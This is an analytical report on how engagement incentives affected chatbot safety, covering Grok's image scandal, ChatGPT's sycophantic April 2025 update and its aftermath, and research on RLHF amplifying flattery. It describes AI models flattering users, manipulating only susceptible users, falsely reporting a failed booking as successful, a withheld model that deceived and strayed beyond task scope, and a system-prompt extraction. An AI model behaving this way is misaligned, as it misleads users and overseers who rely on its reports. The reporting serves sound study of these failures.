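Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its investigation of X on January 12. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, lists the case as open, and Ofcom has not issued a provisional finding. It has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom also found that some accounts could reach pornography without an age check. X fixed the problem, which Ofcom says was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X could be fined up to £18 million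 or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The investigation doesn't include xAI, and British law limits what Ofcom can do about images that a standalone chatbot creates, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026).

The European Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act in late January and has not yet decided the case. The Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission has fined X €120 million, but that fine concerned the blue checkmarks on accounts (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

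The scandal led to a new EU law, which since December 2, 2026 has banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems sold "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent this, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). That clause makes it an offense to leave out a safeguard, so regulators won't have to prove why a company did so. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones.

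In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. It also cites Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent". The state seeks $2,500 for each willful violation. Both suits draw heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence about motive.

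In March, French prosecutors told US authorities that the controversy "may have been deliberately orchestrated" to raise the value of X and xAI, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk, X*. Nothing in the Post's account shows that anyone planned the scandal itself. X did not respond to questions about the French case, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Whether the strategy paid

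Grok gained users in the short run. Average daily downloads of its app from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same period of December, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. In early February it ranked sixth among free iPhone apps in the United States, after previously ranking dozens of places below ChatGPT. The image tools may have attracted the new users, but weeks of headlines or the new model Musk was promoting could also explain the increase.

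Many users didn't stay. Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) cites data from Similarweb, which measures online traffic, showing that Grok fell from second among chatbot apps by daily users in January to fifth in April. Its daily mobile users fell 12% between March and April, from 13.9 million to 12.2 million. The new limits on images may have driven some of them away, which would mean permissiveness had been attracting users.

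Grok's share of chatbot web traffic stayed at about 3% over twelve months, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* lists Grok among the services that were surging. Grok could still be surging with a flat share, because total visits to AI sites rose by 70%. But over the same twelve months, the share of Google's Gemini rose from 7% to 27% and that of Anthropic's Claude from 1.4% to nearly 8%, though neither had a reputation for sexual content.

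In June 2026 several outlets reported that adult material made up most of Grok's traffic. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, put the share at "well over half", and Herald Business gave a similar figure. These reports all rely on one article by Grace Kay and Theo Wayt in The Information, which Gruber (2026) quotes at length. Kay and Wayt's figure came from an estimate by two recent xAI employees, which covered pornographic images and videos, adult role-play and similar activity.

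The quoted passage doesn't include the two employees' method of measuring traffic. If one user in ten makes 50 image requests a day and the other nine ask five questions each, image requests account for 53% of the traffic, although 90% of users make none. So the estimate could be correct even if most people don't come to Grok for pornography.

If adult use is anywhere near half of the total, restoring the old limits would now drive away the users xAI attracted by relaxing them. Replika's restriction of erotic chat similarly upset the people who had paid for it.

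Revenue is harder to trace because none of these reports gives the number of people who subscribed for the image tools or the companions. Demand is plausible, since OpenAI also planned to offer adult content in ChatGPT. But *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* reports that SpaceX listed Grok's adult features as a risk to investors when it prepared to go public.

### Growth or conviction

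Musk may also have loosened the limits on principle. Lawfare notes that in 2023 he was marketing Grok as an "anti-woke" assistant that would answer "spicy" questions, two years before the push for user active seconds. TechCrunch reports that a former employee told The Verge, "safety means censorship, in a sense, to him". The employee was complaining about xAI's disregard for safety, so had little reason to credit Musk with a principle he didn't hold.

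A belief in free speech is consistent with Musk's position that Grok should refuse only what the law forbids. It poorly explains Ani's jealousy, because instructing the character to demand adoration doesn't let anyone speak more freely. Those instructions make conversations longer, which would increase "user active seconds". Even Grok's 2023 marketing could reflect either conviction or commercial motives, since a late entrant to a crowded market needs a way to stand out.

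Neither motive explains the images of children well. xAI's policy prohibited them, and they exposed the company to prosecution. Understaffing, filters that could not recognize new images, and a hurried release explain them better. The push for users may have caused those conditions, but the Post does not report who decided to release the tools in December or what they knew about the warnings.

It would be easier to tell whether Musk favored looser content rules because he believed in free speech or because they attracted users if the rules had clearly driven users away and he had kept them anyway. Grok did lose daily users in the spring of 2026, and the looser rules were still in place that June. Keeping them is consistent with a belief in free speech, but a company that got half its traffic from adult content would also have kept them.

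## ChatGPT: the flattering update of April 2025 and what followed

OpenAI's release of a flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025 is much better documented than xAI's release of Grok's image tools, where it remains unclear who made the decision or what they knew about the warnings. OpenAI published an explanation within days, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. According to both accounts, staff had doubts about the update, and OpenAI released it because the people who tried it liked it.

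### How OpenAI chose HH

Nick Turley joined OpenAI in 2022 to help develop products that would make money, and became head of ChatGPT in 2025. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. Turley recalls that this was controversial because researchers cared about impressive demonstrations and did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

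That month, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. They kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests and A/B tested them on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The size of that gain is not public.

HH also had to undergo a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

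OpenAI released HH despite the Model Behavior team's objection. A rule that picks the most engaging version among those that pass the safety tests would also have selected HH. The team's objection was a judgment with no score or pass mark, so it could not make HH fail.

OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

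Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it before paying users, according to Fortune.

The public mocked a model that test users had preferred, possibly because praise looks more ridiculous in someone else's screenshot than in one's own conversation. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Neither account reports a drop in usage after the launch. If there was none, usage figures alone would have given OpenAI no reason to withdraw HH.

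### What went wrong in training

OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether a response is correct and safe, and whether users like it.

According to OpenAI, the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

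A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let the total reward for a response be

(1 − w) × P + w × U,

where P is its score on the primary signal, U is its score for user approval, and w is the weight on approval. Suppose someone asks about a poor business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 on P and 0.5 on U, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer earns more as long as w is below one third. If w starts at 0.2 and two changes each raise it by 0.1, either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but both together put the flattering one ahead.

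The system prompt may have made matters worse. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt, and Fortune (2025) quotes an instruction from it to "match the user's vibe". This is weak evidence by itself, because models sometimes produce made-up text when users ask for their instructions. But Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

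User approval had also shaped GPT-4o well before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes an internal shift toward user feedback that greatly increased daily active users. One person who worked on the model called the gain a "'wow' bump". The blogger ziyunli quotes more of the article, which reports that ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data did not score much better on science or reasoning, and some staff warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

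So the April update took an existing practice further. OpenAI's two statements describe that practice differently. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI presents thumbs ratings as part of how it normally trains models, and says that this time it "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer explanation, published days later, it lists the ratings among the things the update introduced. OpenAI may have used them before in some other form, but it doesn't say so in either statement.

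### Why no test stopped the launch

The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model, whereas flattery harms a user who has asked for nothing harmful. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but it had not made their work part of the launch process.

OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was working on its own evaluation but had not finished it.

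Georgetown Law connects the failure to earlier cuts in safety work. OpenAI dissolved a team working on long-term AI safety in May 2024, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had greatly reduced the time and resources for safety testing. These cuts may reflect the same priorities, but they don't explain the missing test, because OpenAI had never used a sycophancy test to decide on a launch.

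### Where the two accounts differ

| | OpenAI's account | The Times account |
|---|---|---|
| What the tone testers noticed | The model "felt" slightly off, and some testers worried about its tone and style | Too much validation, and a Slack channel about sycophancy |
| What the A/B test showed | Users liked the model | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| The version OpenAI restored | "More balanced" | Also too flattering |

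The disagreement about the testers matters most because, if the team had already named sycophancy as a problem, the company overruled a specific warning rather than a vague unease. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". This is compatible with the Times account if it means that nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy, but not if it means that no tester raised it. The Slack messages would show what the team said and when, and plaintiffs could ask for them in discovery.

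The omission of daily return is less serious, because OpenAI says elsewhere in the same post that its A/B tests cover "usage patterns". But its explanation does not mention that the flattering version had also brought people back more often.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the Times's account of the restored version. He wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and one of these was GG, the March version that OpenAI went back to. The company did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It traded safety for ability rather than for engagement, although better abilities also attract users.

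### GPT-5 and OpenAI's estimates of distress

GPT-4o remained the default until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. An update in October went further. That month OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of distress, along with the results of two kinds of test:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as clinicians judged them | Score on hard test cases, August version → October version |
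|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% | 50% → 97% |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows overlap. OpenAI drew its sample after GPT-5's release and has published no comparable figure for the spring, so no one can tell from these estimates whether the flattering versions made more people ill. Psychiatrists and other mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

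The last column probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly, so an older model was bound to score poorly. The clinicians' comparison is better evidence, although the clinicians belonged to a network OpenAI had assembled, and any two of them agreed on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

Outsiders also found progress. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. But it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) likewise found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises, but weaker when users described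 feeling addicted to chatbots.

Those remaining weaknesses matter most for the heaviest users. The same MIT lab and OpenAI had earlier found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though heavy use may be a result of their difficulties as well as a cause.

### Complaints of coldness and the Code Orange

Many users disliked GPT-5, which OpenAI had made everyone switch to without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user wrote that "4o wasn't just a tool for me" and credited it with helping them through depression. Other users complained about broken workflows or cheaper models rather than the loss of 4o's warmth.

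In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "quirky", and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. About two weeks later the company published its estimate that more than half a million people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both statements can be true, because Altman was describing how the model responds and the estimate counts the people who need a good response.

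That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He also said that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That meant another 5 million people a day if ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, as Fortune (2026) estimates, or at least 10 million if it had "hundreds of millions", as the Times reports.

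The message is good evidence that ChatGPT's managers saw the new model's lack of warmth as a problem for usage, but it does not show that anyone weakened a safeguard to reach the target. The word "safer" appears in the reporters' paraphrase, so Turley may have complained only that people didn't like the model. In October, the same month the company set the growth goal, OpenAI also updated the model to be more careful with people in distress.

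OpenAI had written in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention." It said it cared more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. A target for daily users does not strictly contradict this, since someone who asks one question a day counts as much as someone who chats for six hours. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company also looks at whether people return, because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

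The pressure grew in December, when Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google's Gemini 3 (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares code red*). Gemini's monthly users had risen from 450 million in July to a reported 650 million in October (eWeek, *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*). Altman told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT, partly through "better use of user signals".

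In the spring, OpenAI had blamed user signals for the flattering update. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman now believed the company had dealt with their worst effects and could benefit from the rest. This view is defensible because a thumbs-down often means something went wrong, and OpenAI by then had a test for sycophancy. But it meant relying on the new tests to catch a problem that the company expected its training to encourage.

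It is unclear whether OpenAI met the 5% goal. The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users, a number the company had hoped to reach by the end of 2025.

Safeguards do not always make ChatGPT less popular. OpenAI tested safety summaries, a feature that helps the model detect risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the feature. A safeguard that acts only in rare conversations has little effect on other conversations, whereas users can notice a change in the model's general warmth in every reply.

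### GPT-4o's retirement and the adult content plan

GPT-4o returned as an option after the backlash, but in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o every day. Fortune estimates this at about 100,000 people, which would be too low if ChatGPT has more daily users than Fortune assumes. Many users objected that the newer GPT-5.2's guardrails discouraged the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. One wrote about being told "I love you": "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it."

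These were among ChatGPT's most attached users, and a company that put attachment above everything else would have kept the model for them. But so small a group has little effect on total usage, and running an old model costs money. OpenAI did give some notice this time, unlike in August.

Adult content in ChatGPT has taken longer than Altman suggested. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that OpenAI has repeatedly postponed the feature and now has no launch date for it, but has not cancelled it. The Brazilian newspaper mentions the difficulty of checking ages, concern about emotional dependence and a shift of resources to other work. If the first two reasons explain the delay, OpenAI held back a feature likely to attract users because of safety concerns, which xAI did not do. If the main reason was the shift of resources, the delay is weak evidence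 of OpenAI's priorities.

### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Raine had signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. In its final messages before he died in April, it gave him practical help with the method.

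Raine died on April 11, about two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update played no part in his death. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safety training may degrade in long conversations. The chatbot might correctly mention a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI was describing a technical fault rather than a choice to favor engagement, but a product that keeps people talking will produce more of the long conversations in which the fault appears.

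Other families and users have sued since. A California court is coordinating many of the private suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, and other lawyers filed four more suits on October 14, 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT over about three months convinced him that life was suffering. The complaint alleges that OpenAI designed the chatbot to maximize engagement, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. These details come from a press release by Tech Justice Law, which represents the plaintiffs and gives only their side.

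On the same day, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly charge the company with making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Another claim concerns the collection of children's data.

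The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so eight courts will hear what is in effect the same argument. The charge about safety claims may be easier to prove than the one about engagement, because the states can compare what OpenAI told parents with what the product did. To prove the engagement charge, they need evidence of why the company made its models flattering, and the public evidence is mostly the same reporting about HH and user signals.

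In another case, a woman suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument about knowledge would be harder to make in Raine's case, because ChatGPT detected enough danger to suggest a crisis line. Whether the chatbot caused a death is a separate question, as it was with Character.AI, and no court appears to have decided it in any of the cases against OpenAI.

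### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a version for 13- to 17-year-olds with stronger protections and alerts to parents when a child may be in serious danger. Common Sense Media had already spent weeks testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts and repeated many of the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Fowler (2026) describes the results for the organization in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*.

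Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But on new accounts linked to a parent, testers posing as teenagers discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering an alert. The testers received only four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but Fowler says the failures continued well beyond that.

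Clinicians had marked the prompts that called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to these before the launch and in 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific health professional fell from 68% to 58%. Fowler does not say how many prompts the clinicians marked. Chance could plausibly explain the drop in hotline mentions if there were 100 in each round, but almost certainly not if there were 400. ChatGPT may also have replaced some hotline referrals with advice to see a trusted adult, which would be a poor substitute for a teenager in immediate danger.

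OpenAI had promised that the teen version would not encourage emotional dependence. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to the chatbot too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Companion apps give similar replies when users say goodbye, although this tester had not said she wanted to leave. Across the conversations about friendship, the answers were no better than before the launch.

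Many teenagers may never get these protections. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts. They dropped hints about their age, such as mentions of middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. OpenAI's age prediction never moved the accounts to the teen version, even when ChatGPT's reply mentioned the age they had given.

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can show that the protections work. The group campaigns on this issue, but it also took part in the 2025 comparison that favored GPT-5, so it does not condemn everything OpenAI releases. Robbie Torney, who leads its AI programs, says in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. The tests do not show why. The alert system may be slow because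 it is unfinished, and nothing in the results shows that OpenAI held it back to protect usage.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026 Altman told TIME that OpenAI was slowing down and that safety mattered more than momentum, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*. The company was preparing to go public and had reason to offer reassurance, so a decision the following month is stronger evidence than his statement.

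On September 28, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had launched earlier that month. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always stay within the scope of its tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and making it persistent enough to finish difficult work.

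After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to let behavior problems such as deception block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It kept that promise when it held back Astra, a finished flagship model. The decision was easier because OpenAI had just admitted that its AI agents had broken into government websites and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, and another incident would have been very damaging.

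Astra's faults also differ from HH's in how they affect engagement. Customers do not want an agent that misreports what it has done, so OpenAI protected its reputation as well as its users by withholding Astra. Test users preferred HH, however, and came back to it more often. OpenAI has not reported withholding a model that test users preferred in this way.

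## What happens when models are trained on user approval

An AI company can lose a safeguard without anyone deciding to weaken it, whereas someone at Meta had to decide to postpone private accounts for teenagers and someone at Epic had to turn down a confirmation screen. A chatbot's willingness to contradict users comes from training, and more training on what users like can erode it, as happened in ChatGPT's April 2025 update. In such a case, a court may find no internal memo proposing the change because none was written.

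### How a slight preference grows

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of replies. Engineers first use these choices to build a reward model, a separate model that scores replies. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies while keeping it fairly close to its original behavior. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this training makes a model more sycophantic.

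In the most common kind of reward model, the gap between two scores reflects how often people prefer one reply to the other:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If people choose a flattering reply over a frank one 55% of the time, the flattering reply scores ln(55/45), or about 0.2, more than the frank one. Training then maximizes

average score − (1/β) × distance from the original model,

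where β is the strength of the training. The solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The odds of a flattering reply therefore grow by a factor of (55/45)^β.

Suppose a model originally flatters in 20% of its replies to people with poor business ideas. For simplicity, assume all flattering replies have the same score, and so do all frank ones.

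| Strength of training (β) | Replies that flatter |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

At β = 10, most replies are flattering, although people chose the frank reply in 45% of the comparisons. Training does not reproduce this 55–45 split because it pushes the model toward whichever reply scores higher, and a narrow majority is enough to determine which one does.

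The same arithmetic can reduce flattery. If 55% of choices favor the frank reply, training at β = 10 cuts flattery from 20% of replies to about 3%. The result also depends on how often the model flattered before training. With the original preference for flattery, the same training would raise a rate of 1 in 1,000 replies to about 7 in 1,000.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor sycophantic replies. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on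 the others.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief tends to prefer the reply that repeats it. They have not tested this, but a chatbot's thumbs-up button does collect ratings from the person who asked the question.

### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

Chai Research, the maker of the companion app Chai, deliberately selected chatbot replies for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model built from the app's own records. Depending on the version, the model counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, if the user did not ask for a different reply, or only if both were true. The researchers left the chatbot itself unchanged. It wrote four replies to each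 message, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

They tried all three definitions on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared each group with one that had no reward model:

| What counted as a good reply | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user kept talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user did not ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
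| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 users in 100 would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain raises that to 13. The abstract also reports conversations up to 70% longer, but that figure comes from a different test. In the test discussed here, the reward for continued conversation produced the longest chats and the smallest gain in retention, so a company that wants users to return may do better by avoiding bad replies than by prolonging conversations.

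Irvine and colleagues report no measure of harm. Under the first definition, "before you go, I want to say one more thing" would have counted as an excellent reply, since people tend to answer it. However, De Freitas and colleagues later found that Chai gave fewer manipulative farewells than the other four commercial apps they audited, so selecting replies this way need not produce many such farewells. The Chai researchers also found that one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and a safety check that added a second would presumably have about the same effect.

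*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the same problem in a production chatbot. The chatbot's developers judged predictions of user behavior unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the ratings rewarded flattery. The developers still used the predictions to rank candidate replies. Ranking is a milder use than training, but Shapira and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring of several replies also amplifies whatever raises the score.

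User approval can also decide which models a company releases. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) presents a reward model that predicts how often users will give a "Love" reaction. Across ten versions of a chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in "Love" reactions measured in A/B tests. The paper recommends using the reward model to block any version predicted to get fewer of these reactions. That would make it a guardrail metric for approval, which might block a franker model.

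### Manipulating only the users who reward it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on user feedback would make it harmful. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its replies up or down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

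Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted support for a plan such as taking drugs again, the model learned to encourage them. In another scenario, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it themselves, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

In these first tests every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic for the conversations about drugs, so the researchers made only 2% of users susceptible in that setting. The model still learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else suitable advice. Background notes described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that description. Real users don't come with such notes, though an assistant that remembers earlier conversations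 may have similar information.

A company could easily miss harmful advice that a model gives only to susceptible users. If 2% of users were susceptible and the model gave harmful advice to all of them and nobody else, its overall rate of harmful advice would be only 2%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users. Knowledge tests may not help either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), chatbots with more sycophantic personas were less accurate when users pressed them, but about as accurate as the others on general knowledge.

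An A/B test could count some of the manipulation as improvement. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can raise its average rating without getting better at any given task, by changing what people ask for. For example, it can suggest easy follow-up tasks.

### Gains and costs in simulated markets

A company may also train a model to win customers without using a thumbs-up button. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who chose between two messages. El and Zou trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's reasons. They told the models to stay truthful.

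The table gives the results for the version that learned from reasons. The gain is in percentage points above an even split, so +5.9 means the trained model won 55.9% of contests against the same model before training. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content.

| Task and model | Gain | Share of messages flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
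| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; encouraging unsafe behavior 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; encouraging unsafe behavior 1.0% → 1.4% |

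The flagged share rose in nine of the ten comparisons. The abstract gives the increases in relative terms, which makes them sound larger. For example, it reports a rise in disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% as a 188.6% increase. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although those numbers come from two differently trained versions of Llama.

Deception can account for very little of Llama's 5.9-point gain in sales, although the word "bargain" suggests that it produced the gain. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by only 0.3 percentage points after training. Even if all of those extra pitches had won their contests instead of half of them, they would account for less than 0.2 points of the gain. The rest came from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag as misleading, so a company could have removed the flagged ones and kept almost all of the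 gain. In elections there may be a real tradeoff, because the extra populism and disinformation in Qwen's messages could account for as much as 2.4 points of its 3-point gain.

Later evidence is mixed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception by bargaining agents, again only in simulation. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in deception after 50 steps of reinforcement learning. Deception rose by 2 points when the reward favored business results and fell by 2 when it favored honesty. Longer training might have produced a clearer difference.

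### Why people prefer the model that flatters them

All of this depends on people rewarding flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with people. Across 3,027 requests for advice, human replies endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do in 39% of cases. The models' rate was 48% higher, which appears to mean percentage points and would put it at about 87%. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes in which a Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

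These rates leave out replies that took no clear side and so counted as neither flattery nor criticism. Such replies made up more than two-thirds of the typical model's answers to the advice requests. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

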